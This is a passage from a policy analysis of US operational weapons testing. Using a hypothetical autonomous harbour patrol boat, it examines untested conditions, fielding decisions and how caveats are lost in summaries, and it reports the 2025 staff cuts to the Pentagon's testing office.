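Some gaps result from what happened in a particular test. The instruments failed during the LRASM firing, and the reload vehicles broke down during the IFPC demonstration. A programme can repair the equipment and repeat the trial.

Other gaps would remain however well a programme ran its test, because the Pentagon lacks the necessary ranges, targets or models. Testers could not expose the jammer to some enemy systems because no range could represent them. DOT&E reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community. It also warns that the Pentagon's main rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them, so this kind of gap can widen even while testing continues.

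| Shortfall in the test infrastructure | What testers cannot examine properly | What DOT&E recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Too little connected airspace | Long-range weapons and the threats they will face | More airspace and links between ranges |
| Too few kinds of radar, GPS and data-link jammers | Systems that depend on radio signals, in realistic congestion | More transmitters of more kinds |
| Too few environments for several uncrewed systems at once | How uncrewed systems affect a mission | Shared ranges with radio spectrum, instruments and up-to-date stand-ins for threats |
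| No credible simulated range for autonomous systems | Their software and hardware under realistic conditions | Investment in such a range |

Missile defence has a similar gap. The Missile Defense Agency was building a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. According to DOT&E, the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". The agency also expects replacements for the two ageing ships that collect data from missile tests to be fully ready in fiscal 2030 and 2031. It has received the money for one replacement and part of the money for the other.

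A report should distinguish these two kinds of gap because different people can close them. If the patrol boat's testers had access to a GPS jammer but ran out of time to use it, the programme manager can pay for another week at sea. If no range has a jammer that resembles the enemy's, another week would not close the gap, and the decision authority has to choose between waiting for the equipment and restricting the boat's use. The gap inventory could record the distinction in its column of reasons, with entries such as "jammer available but not used" or "no suitable jammer on any range".

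Sometimes the evidence exists but the evaluators cannot see it. Ukraine has used Patriot air defence systems against Russian attacks, but DOT&E states that it does not have access to the US Army's data to assess how Patriot performed. The Army could close this gap by sharing the data, whereas more ranges would not help.

### What unclassified summaries leave out

A "no" in the five-question table applies only to the unclassified entry. DOT&E put further findings on IFPC, the Triton and the jammer in classified reports during 2025, and it planned classified reports on the Missile Defense System and LRASM for fiscal 2026. Any of these may contain the numbers and conditions missing from the public entries, so readers cannot tell from the table whether DOT&E gave decision-makers too little information.

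Secrecy also makes omissions hard to interpret. If an entry does not mention jamming, the testers may have examined it and found no problem, not tested it, or described the results in a classified annex. IFPC's soldiers defeated "a subset of threats", for example, but the public cannot learn which ones. DOT&E usually refers readers to the classified report, so they know more information exists, but it does not always say whether the missing detail concerns a test result or an untested condition.

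The entries can also become outdated. DOT&E published the fiscal 2025 edition in March 2026, about five months after that year ended. By then, a programme that receives new software every few months could be using a version the entry does not mention.

### The restriction of July 2026

Until 30 July 2026, anyone could compare entries from different years of DOT&E's annual reports on the Pentagon's website. That day, DOT&E's Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the unclassified reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need an access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

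The department argues, plausibly, that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into profiles of American vulnerabilities. Comparing two LRASM entries by hand reveals how long the missile's live firings remained benign and when a warhead test failed, and software could make the same comparison across every programme and year. But overseers need to make such comparisons too, because only someone who read both entries could have noticed that the reason for the failed warhead test had disappeared. The older editions had been public for years, so a serious adversary has probably kept copies, and restricting them now may inconvenience new readers more than it protects the weapons.

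Greg Williams of POGO, the watchdog group, objected on legal grounds. He said the 1983 law that created the test office made clear that its annual reports should be unclassified and free of distribution controls. He also cited a 2011 law under which each unclassified report to Congress should be posted online, and said he did not see how the department could avoid that requirement "without involving Congress". In a press statement, the department described the move as a security measure and said defence partners would keep their access. Neither point addresses his argument about the 2011 law, which concerns public access.

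Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, objected that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths and waste billions of dollars. She also recalled Henninger's 2025 nomination hearing, where Henninger had promised to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible". Henninger did not respond to a request for comment.

Officials had removed the annual reports from the website before, for a short time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organizations. The 2026 restriction came after defence officials had blocked publication of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 earlier that year, for the first time in more than two decades. POGO can add new editions of DOT&E's annual report to its public archive only if it obtains them.

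Since before this dispute, DoDM 5000.102, the Pentagon's manual on validating simulations, has required testers to protect shortfalls that an adversary could exploit. The model statement for the patrol boat would probably need such protection, because an enemy could learn from it that the boat might fail in every encounter during continuous jamming.

A drafter can write two versions. The classified one names the jamming and gives the 100 percent figure. The public one might read, "We did not test some forms of electronic interference, and we do not know how the boat would perform under them. Untested conditions make up about 15 percent of expected encounters. A classified annex names them all." Readers without clearance would then know that the gap exists and roughly how often the boat would meet untested conditions, and a member of Congress would know which document to request.

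## Using stated gaps in fielding decisions

The patrol boat's statement goes to an official who decides whether the Navy may use the boat, and under what conditions. The kind of decision determines how much the official learns about the untested conditions and whether there is still time to test them.

### What the decision-maker receives, and when

Before a major programme can begin full-rate production, DOT&E must report on the initial operational test and say whether it considers the test adequate. The official should therefore have DOT&E's verdicts and recommendations as well as the service test agency's list of limitations. This is fuller evidence than officials usually have for the other decisions, but it arrives late. By the time the list shows that nobody tested the boat in heavy seas, the Navy may already have paid for a production line, and waiting for more trials will be expensive.

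Early fielding means sending a system to units before its operational testing is complete. The official should ask for the service test agency's evaluation of the risk to troops, because DOT&E's report may not include such an evaluation if the Pentagon classifies the step as a fielding decision rather than an interim decision.

When a programme uses the middle tier of acquisition, the official may hear nothing from DOT&E. Its oversight list includes few of these programmes, and the pathway is outside the office's formal mandate, as Military Times reports. The service's test agency must still state the limitations. But follow-on operational testing does not apply to these programmes, so the official should use the approval itself to order a later jamming trial.

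A programme manager can also learn about gaps too late to close them. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, programmes typically did not see test findings until somebody had signed the report. The gap inventory exists from the first day of testing, so the test director can send it to the programme manager every month. A manager who learns in March that there is no usable wave model has time to pay for one before a decision in December.

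### The senior review of autonomous weapons

DoDD 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, adds a separate approval review. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The patrol boat only watches and reports, so the review would not apply to it. If the Navy added a gun that the boat could aim and fire by itself, the review probably would apply.

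Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. DOT&E has a representative on the directive's working group, which gives testers one route for raising a gap. Test results may not exist at the first approval, but the officials can still ask for the signed scenario space and compare it with the gap inventory at the second.

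Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the scope the officials approved. An armed patrol boat's inventory would have entries for three of these: later software builds, heavy seas and GPS jamming. The drafter can use those entries to define the scope. If the officials approve the boat for "harbour defence", the Navy could move it to a stormier harbour and argue that nothing has changed. That argument is much harder to make if they approve it "on software build 7, in seas up to moderate, without GPS jamming".

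The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the 2012 directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review.

The directive's text may also have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, so drafters should check for a newer version. The memorandum also defines two terms useful for describing gaps. Reliability is performance without failure "under given conditions", while robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". The patrol boat's 2,000 clean encounters are evidence of reliability but hardly any of robustness. The White House requires national security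 agencies to assure both, so an official can cite the memorandum when asking for a jamming trial.

### Choosing a response to a gap

An official who knows about a gap in testing can order more tests, restrict the system's use, add monitoring or a human check, field the system in stages, or accept the risk in writing. Officials can combine these responses, and they probably should if the tests did not cover jamming.

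More testing makes sense when the result could change the fielding decision and would arrive in time. A week at sea with a borrowed jammer might meet both conditions. But if the Navy would keep the boat in port during storms whatever the tests showed, the storm trials can be postponed. A programme may also run the tests it is equipped for instead of the ones it needs. For example, it might run another 10,000 encounters in calm water when the gap is jamming.

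Restricting the boat to the tested domain works best when the untested condition is uncommon, staff can measure it before the boat sails, and crewed vessels can cover it instead. Rough seas meet all three requirements. Harbour staff can check the forecast and a wave buoy, and the standard definition of "moderate" covers waves up to 2.5 metres.

A restriction on operating under jamming is harder to enforce, because the boat may not detect that it is outside the conditions it was tested in. A crude jammer drowns out the GPS signal, and the receiver can report the loss. But an enemy can instead send false GPS signals, known as spoofing, which make the boat miscalculate its position while its instruments look normal. If the enemy also blocks the radio link, the supervisor cannot call the boat back. Even if the restriction works perfectly, an enemy can easily send the patrol home by jamming it,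 so the Navy would need a crewed launch on standby.

The Navy can build a restriction into the boat as well as writing it in the orders. For example, the boat could return to port by radar whenever its GPS position disagreed with its radar fix on the harbour wall. The testers would have to test this safeguard too, but that is easier than testing the whole mission under jamming, because they only need to find out whether the boat detects the false signals and gets home, not how well it patrols while receiving them.

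Written restrictions can also fail in the field. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. Some analysts say forces in Libya used the drone to attack convoys and retreating troops without a data link to an operator, which would have made it fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this.

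Monitoring suits failures that develop slowly enough for someone to intervene. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability both to monitor a system and to "take corrective action as needed", so a log that nobody reads is not enough. A human check also needs information that does not come from the part that failed. If the boat labels a fast dinghy as a fishing boat and sends only the label ashore, the supervisor has no reason to object. A camera image would give the supervisor a chance to catch the mistake. One person could check the 20 images that one boat sends each night, but 30 boats would send 600, and the supervisor would probably start trusting the labels.

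In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly argues that service members need to understand an AI system's limitations and recognise when they should not leave a decision to it. Supervisors can do this only if somebody gives them a list of what the tests did not cover.

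Officials should not assume that monitoring will happen. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organizations about ten selected AI projects for *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 (ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*). Three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

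The survey is small compared with the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. "Don't know" is also different from "no", and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage monitoring, but they come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, and the office that promotes them had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. An official who makes approval conditional on monitoring should therefore state in the approval who will do the monitoring, who will pay for it and when it will start.

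Fielding in stages suits untested conditions that will occur soon, while mistakes would still do little harm. Suppose the harbour has 20 encounters a night and 6 percent of them are in heavy seas. A boat accompanied by a crewed launch would then have about 60 such encounters in 50 nights. If it handled all 60, the upper bound on its failure rate in heavy seas would be about 5 percent, or higher if the encounters came from only two or three storms and so were not independent. Jamming might not occur until an enemy attacked, so the early stages could provide no evidence of how the boat handles it.

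A stage can also become permanent. In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems, Hegseth told approvers to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not apply to patrol boats, but the Navy could use the same kind of approval for them. An interim approval for the boat should have an end date and list the evidence that the Navy must produce by then. Anyone quoting the memo should use the corrected version, which Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

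Accepting the risk in writing makes sense when the need is urgent and the other responses would take too long or leave some risk. The acceptance should name the untested condition, the worst plausible result, the precautions and an expiry date. For the patrol boat it might read, "I accept that nobody has tested this boat under GPS jamming and that it may fail in every encounter while jamming lasts. A crewed launch will stand by. This acceptance ends on 30 June or when the Navy replaces software build 7, whichever comes first." The document is of little use if the signer is not responsible for the crews or if the crews never see it.

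Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, but ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. An official who has to justify only refusals has an incentive to approve. Requiring officials to sign when they accept an untested condition would reduce that incentive.

### The patrol-boat decision

Suppose the Navy is considering three options:

- field the boat without limits
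- field it, but keep it in port during GPS jamming and in seas above moderate
- run another 1,000 simulated encounters in the excluded conditions, then field it without limits if there are no new failures

Suppose heavy seas account for 6 percent of expected encounters, GPS jamming for 6 percent and visibility between haze and fog for 3 percent, with no overlap. The excluded conditions then make up 15 percent. The figure for jamming is a guess.

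If the testers draw the 1,000 encounters at random from the excluded conditions and see no new failures, the 95 percent upper bound for those conditions is:

1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent

The overall bound then falls from about 15 percent to about 0.2 percent, with each part again calculated at 97.5 percent confidence.

Both figures apply to the real boat only if the simulator is valid in the excluded conditions, and it cannot yet simulate any of them. The Navy would first need a wave model, a model of the jammed receiver, finer visibility settings, and sea measurements to validate all three. Without those measurements, 1,000 runs without a failure would show only that the simulated boat rarely fails, and the upper bound on the real boat's failure rate in those conditions would still be 100 percent.

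The table gives the worst case for new failures as a share of all expected encounters.

| | Field without limits | Restrict for seas and jamming | 1,000 more clean runs, then field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters the boat handles | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Encounters left to crewed launches | None | 12% | None |
| Worst case if the simulator is right wherever testers have used it | About 15% | About 3% | About 0.2% |
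| Worst case if the simulator is right only where sea trials support it | About 41% | About 29% | About 41% |
| Main requirement | A commander who accepts the risk | A boat that stays in port or returns when it should | New models and live data |

The extra runs give the lowest figure if the Navy trusts the simulator, but without sea trials to support the simulator, doing them is no better than fielding the boat untested. The 0.3 percent figure is also an average over three different conditions. About 400 of the 1,000 runs would include jamming, and 400 runs without a failure support a bound of only about 0.75 percent. The commander should use that figure for a night of continuous jamming, but only if the simulator is valid.

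The runs could still be worthwhile if they produced failures. If the simulated boat lost its position in half of the jamming runs, the Navy would have a good reason to keep the restriction and to try the same scenarios at sea.

The restriction lowers the worst case without new models, but how much depends on enforcement. If half of the restricted encounters happen before anyone notices that conditions have changed, the worst case in the table rises from about 3 percent to about 9 percent. Crewed launches would handle an average of two to three encounters a night (12 percent of 20), but heavy seas can last all night, so the Navy needs enough launches to cover a whole night's encounters.

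A tighter restriction would confine the boat to calm and slight seas in clear weather or haze, where sea trials support the simulator. The boat would then handle only 60 percent of encounters, but the worst case would be about 0.7 percent of all expected encounters. The Navy would probably choose this if a failure could sink a ferry and launches were plentiful.

On these figures, restricting the boat's use in rough seas and jamming is the most reasonable choice for the first months, provided that launches are available and the boat can detect jamming. Meanwhile, the Navy could start sea trials in the excluded conditions. As calculated earlier, 60 clean trials would lower the overall bound to about 1 percent without requiring new models, if the Navy trusted the simulator in the tested domain. Fielding the boat without limits is hard to justify unless the harbour would otherwise have no guard.

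### The case for speed

The harbour may have no other guard. Suppose the crewed launches can patrol only every other night, so half of the approaching craft meet no patrol. On the other nights, a boat that failed in 41 percent of encounters would still be better than nothing if each failure only meant a missed craft. Each month of testing would then mean more missed craft, which an official who reads only about the risks of fielding will overlook. The comparison changes if a failure could cause a collision, or if the Navy cuts the launches because it trusts the boat.

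Hegseth made this argument in general terms in November 2025, when he presented his overhaul of weapons buying. He said the department was willing to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. He was also open to buying "the 85% solution" and improving it with industry over time. In January 2026 he applied the argument to AI, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

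Some evidence supports him. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, compared with about ten years for 82 programmes in 2019. A weapon that takes 12 years may arrive after the threat has changed. A Council on Foreign Relations article argues that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending, but warns that reform will fail if it undermines the testing that shows whether new weapons work.

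The argument is weak because some shortcuts increase operational risk rather than acquisition risk. If the Navy buys two competing patrol boats and scraps one, it loses money but the sailors are no less safe. Sailors may be in danger, however, if they rely on a boat that skipped its jamming trials. Fielding the boat sooner may still reduce operational risk overall, but the official can judge this only by comparing the danger of waiting with the danger of the untested conditions.

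No one can accept a risk that hasn't been stated. The patrol boat is an 85 percent solution, since its tested domain covers 85 percent of expected encounters. The Navy could sensibly buy it if it knew which encounters made up the other 15 percent. Writing down the gaps takes far less time than closing them, so the need for speed is a poor reason to leave them out.

Better-timed testing can also reduce the conflict. In its December 2025 audit, GAO compared Pentagon policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (virtual copies of the product) and ask users for feedback throughout. Policies for software and urgent programmes included some of these practices, but those for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most weapons acquisition spending, largely did not. GAO also found no evidence that the eight weapons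 programmes it reviewed had implemented the practices.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Hegseth announced his overhaul after GAO had sent the department its draft, so GAO did not assess whether the overhaul would solve the problems it had found.

Testing the patrol boat in cycles would mean trying an early version in rough water while the designers could still change the hull or the cameras. But each cycle also produces a new software build that needs its own evidence. Repeating the sea trials for every build would be expensive, even if repeating 2,000 simulated encounters is cheap, so the inventory should show which build each trial tested.

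The Pentagon plans to rely more on field use to judge autonomous systems. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth established in September 2026, is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that the department would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). An exercise with real jammers could provide the evidence missing for the patrol boat. An exercise on a calm, clear day would leave the same gaps as the simulation, and combat would expose them only after the Navy had started to depend on the boat.

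The same organization may end up both testing the systems and using them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. It also describes a Senate proposal to give a similar command its own operational test authority, though Congress may not adopt it. Combining the roles could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. But a commander eager to use the boats would also help decide which conditions to test them in, so somebody outside that command should keep a signed copy of the original scenario space.

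## How unstated gaps make a system look ready

The testers' statement on the patrol boat listed heavy seas and GPS jamming as untested conditions, so the official could choose between a restriction, more trials and a written acceptance of risk. Many people who influence a fielding decision may never see such a statement. They see a slide, a chart or a sentence in somebody else's report, any of which can be accurate without mentioning what was not tested.

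### From the test log to next year's report

Suppose the boat succeeded in 1,999 of the 2,000 random encounters, and in the other it lost track of a dinghy in fog and dense traffic, a failure the testers had already listed. Several people then pass this result along, and none of them writes anything they believe to be false.

The programme office prepares a slide that reads, "The boat succeeded in 99.95 percent of encounters." That is correct for simulated encounters within the tested domain, and it would be correct however badly the boat performed in the harbour. An admiral who reads it will probably think of all encounters in the harbour, but the testers excluded 15 percent of those. If the boat failed in every excluded encounter, its success rate in the harbour would be about 85 percent. If it also failed in fog and moderate seas, where no sea trials support the simulator, the rate would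 be about 60 percent.

A reader who sees only a single percentage also cannot tell how good the simulator was. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that simulations can produce overly optimistic results that mislead decision-makers, and that unvalidated models "risk creating false confidence".

Next, suppose DOT&E judges the testing "adequate to evaluate the boat within the tested domain". A staff officer shortens this to "DOT&E found the testing adequate", and a busy reader takes "adequate" to mean "complete". But a test can be adequate even if it proves that the boat sinks, and DOT&E rated the test of the Navy's new jamming pods adequate despite the test's known gaps.

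The programme office then makes a readiness chart, colouring a condition amber if somebody has reported a problem there and green if nobody has.

| Condition | Evidence | Colour on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Slight seas in clear weather | Few failures; sea trials support the simulator | Green |
| Slight seas in haze | Few failures; sea trials support the simulator | Green |
| Moderate seas | No new failures in simulation; no sea trials | Green |
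| Fog with dense traffic | A known failure | Amber |
| Heavy seas | No runs | Green |
| GPS jamming | No runs | Green |

Five of the six rows are green, but only two of those five have live data. Fog looks worse than jamming on the chart only because the testers looked for failures in fog. A programme manager who wants a green chart therefore has a reason to test fewer conditions. Adding a grey rating for "no evidence" would remove most of that incentive and leave three green rows, one amber and two grey.

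A year later, the Navy wants a second batch of boats with software build 8. An analyst who has the chart but not the test log writes, "Previous testing found no problems under GPS jamming." A budget office cites the analyst. An official now finds three documents that agree about jamming, although all three are based on a test with no jamming runs.

If each writer in such a chain has an 80 percent chance of keeping a caveat, and they decide independently, the caveat has only a 41 percent chance of surviving four summaries (0.8⁴). Later writers cannot restore a caveat they have never seen. The analyst should therefore cite the gap inventory instead of the chart, and state which software build the testers used.

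### Experiments with incomplete lists

Lost caveats would do less harm if readers noticed that something was missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested a similar ability with a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full version had seven major branches, including a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems".

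One group saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three major branches. If the second group had fully allowed for the missing causes, they would have counted those cases under "all other problems". But experienced mechanics raised their figure for that branch to only about half of what it should have been, and college students did worse.

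This also makes the listed problems look more important than they are. In an invented example, people with the full tree assign 40 cases to the three branches missing from the shortened tree and 10 to "all other problems". People with the shortened tree should then assign 50 to "all other problems". If they assign only 25, the other 25 go to the branches they can see. An official who reads only about the patrol boat's known failures might likewise worry too much about fog and too little about jamming.

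Later researchers called this effect pruning bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reported that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but still did not fully adjust for the missing categories. A naval officer would therefore probably notice that jamming was missing sooner than a budget analyst would, but the testers should not count on either to do so.

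Researchers have proposed several explanations. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of them:

- **Availability:** people judge by the causes that come to mind, and unlisted causes are less likely to.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure what each branch covers, so they may put a missing cause under one that remains.
- **Credibility:** people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

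To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the cause is availability, the report should name the untested conditions. If the cause is ambiguity, the drafter should define each row so that nobody assumes "rough weather" includes seas above moderate. If readers trust the list too much, the testers should state who wrote it and how they looked for omissions.

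A rival explanation is that people start by dividing the probability equally among whatever categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports this pattern in five studies, which covered both separate events and continuous quantities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

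On this account, a cause that is missing from the list never receives an equal share of its own. If an official sees three known failures of the patrol boat and a row for "anything else", equal shares would put 25 percent of future failures in that last row. If the drafter adds separate rows for heavy seas, jamming, in-between visibility and later software, each of the eight rows gets 12.5 percent. The four untested conditions and "anything else" now total 62.5 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the boat. Naming a gap therefore gives it weight, but that weight may be wrong, and the shares of expected use in the gap inventory can help readers correct it.

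The evidence for equal starting shares has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the method before researchers collect data. It found support for the effect, which depended more on context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the number of categories still influenced untrained people when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

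The effect may differ in a Pentagon briefing. Most people can think of reasons why a car won't start, but few officials know as much about how a neural network fails at sea, so they might overlook even more. But officials can question the testers, and may have weeks to do so. The experiments are good evidence that readers adjust too little for what a list leaves out, but they cannot show how often this has changed a fielding decision.

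### Gaps nobody knew and gaps nobody passed on

If the patrol boat fails in service, investigators should find out whether anyone knew about the gap beforehand. For example, a smuggler might slip past while the boat follows a decoy, a case missing from both the table of factors and the gap inventory. The Navy would then have needed a wider search for missing factors. Better summaries would not have helped, because the testers had nothing to summarize.

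Now suppose the boat leaves its patrol area because an enemy jams its GPS receiver. The inventory has a dated entry for jamming, but the slide and the readiness chart omit it. A wider search would not have prevented this failure, because the testers already knew about the gap and the information never got past the programme office. The Navy should send the inventory directly to the decision authority and the crews.

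Someone outside the test team can also know about a gap. If the contractor's engineers had recorded that the identification software performs poorly in low sun, and the testers never saw that record, the investigators should ask why the contractor did not share it. They can usually tell the cases apart by comparing the dates on the scenario space, the inventory and the briefing.

A statement about the limits of testing should count as a warning of an accident only if it named the condition involved and reached someone who could have acted on it. "Not all conditions could be tested" names no condition, though somebody can still find such a sentence after an accident and call it a warning.

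The M16 rifle and the Sergeant York air-defence gun are notorious in the history of DOT&E, but neither is clear evidence that an unstated gap led to a failure. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited both in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth opposing his cuts to the office (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They wrote that the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create DOT&E in 1983, after scandals had exposed weaknesses in operational testing. Their examples were the M16, which malfunctioned in the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York, which failed tests.

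The Sergeant York is a poor example of a hidden gap because testing revealed its problems. The M16 failed in combat, but Warren and Norcross do not identify a condition that its testers left out, or show that officials knew of one. They are also critics making a case, so their letter cannot replace an official inquiry. The two weapons are better evidence of the general need for independent testing.

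DOT&E's annual reports contain a smaller but clearer example of a known detail being left out. The 2024 entry on the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile gives the reason for the failed warhead test, but the 2025 entry omits the reason. The omission may have done no harm, but both entries came from the same office, whose staff know the subject well.

### GAO's audit of the cuts to DOT&E

To notice a missing condition, someone needs the time and knowledge to compare the test plan with how the system will be used. DOT&E has had fewer such people since Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff in May 2025. GAO audited the effects from January to June 2026 and published its findings in GAO-26-108859, which has an appendix listing the authorized civilian positions in each part of DOT&E.

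| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (added here) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The later totals match other accounts, but the first does not. Warren and Norcross, citing GAO's briefing, give 126 positions before the cuts, 37 more than the table. Military Times reports that the reorganization eliminated two directorates, and their positions may account for some or all of the difference.

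The size of the cut also depends on whether one counts total staff or authorized civilian positions. According to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, 94 in all. Hegseth's memo allowed for 46, including 15 military personnel, a cut of about half. Authorized civilian positions fell by about three quarters, from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that only 106 of the 126 positions were filled.

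Sources disagree more seriously about how many programmes DOT&E oversees. GAO's table shows between 237 and 266 programmes on the oversight list in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. The count then fell by 92, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense instead reports that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025, before 90 were removed, which would leave only 83. It appears to have mistaken the final count for the starting one.

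POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives a third version, a drop of 99, and lists the Army's new rifle among the affected programmes. That matches the fall from 251 to 152 in Lebanon24's *The Pentagon withholds weapons test reports*, an Arabic article relaying a report from the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. The starting figure is plausible, since Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) put the list at over 250 programmes that May.

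The end points of 152 and 173 are harder to reconcile. DOT&E may have added 21 programmes back later in the year, or some programmes may have been counted differently. GAO's figures are the best to quote because they come from DOT&E's own data and cover five years. On either count, the list shrank by more than a third.

Each remaining employee still has more to do. The office had 265 programmes and 106 filled civilian positions, or 2.5 programmes per civilian. It later had 173 programmes and 45 positions, or 3.8 programmes per civilian even if every position was filled. These are rough averages, since some staff do not assess programmes and some programmes need far more attention than others.

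Because of this workload, DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, warned GAO about "undocumented operational shortfalls". These shortfalls could be of either kind described above, since an overworked officer might not notice that a test plan leaves out jamming, or might notice but have no time to write it down. Military Times reports that the officers pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which an officer would need to understand to question the patrol boat's lack of jamming trials.

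GAO also reported that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that officers lost some of the secure workspace they need for classified programmes. Without the data, an officer would have found it harder to check a programme's summary against the original results. The cuts also eliminated senior deputy directors whose rank, according to Military Times, had given DOT&E roughly the standing of a two-star general with the services. A more junior official may find it harder to insist on an unwelcome caveat.

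GAO reported this as a risk, not a confirmed failure. The officers know the work, so their warning deserves weight, but they had just lost colleagues and had an interest in restoring the office. If they are right, a confirmed case might take years to appear, because auditors have difficulty finding a shortfall that nobody has documented.

GAO's summary attributes the claim about increased risk to the action officers, but later accounts of the warning omit that attribution. Military Times presents the claim as GAO's conclusion, and Warren and Norcross introduce it with "According to GAO". The difference is small and probably innocent, but a reader of their letter would think the auditors had reached this judgement themselves.

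The Department of Defense gave different reasons for the reorganization. In his memo, Hegseth cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which he said made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Replacing outside contractors and duplicated work with a smaller staff could be reasonable if the office still did everything the law requires. Warren and Norcross complained in August 2026 that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked for the studies behind the savings figure. DOT&E had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization affected its testing work, and as of June 2026 it was still analysing its workload.

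Several unnamed sources gave Defense News another reason. They said DOT&E had decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, and officials feared this would slow the programme and raise its cost. The sources also described long-standing tension between the office and the military services. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a signed memo, but the two do not conflict, because an official could believe the office was wasteful and also resent its latest decision.

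The shorter list creates the same problem as the green rows on the patrol boat's chart. DOT&E may have no findings against a programme because it found the programme sound or because it never examined it. An official who reads "no DOT&E concerns" should ask whether the programme was on the list at the time. Outsiders now find this harder to check because DOT&E has restricted access to its annual reports.

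### When the list of caveats grows too long

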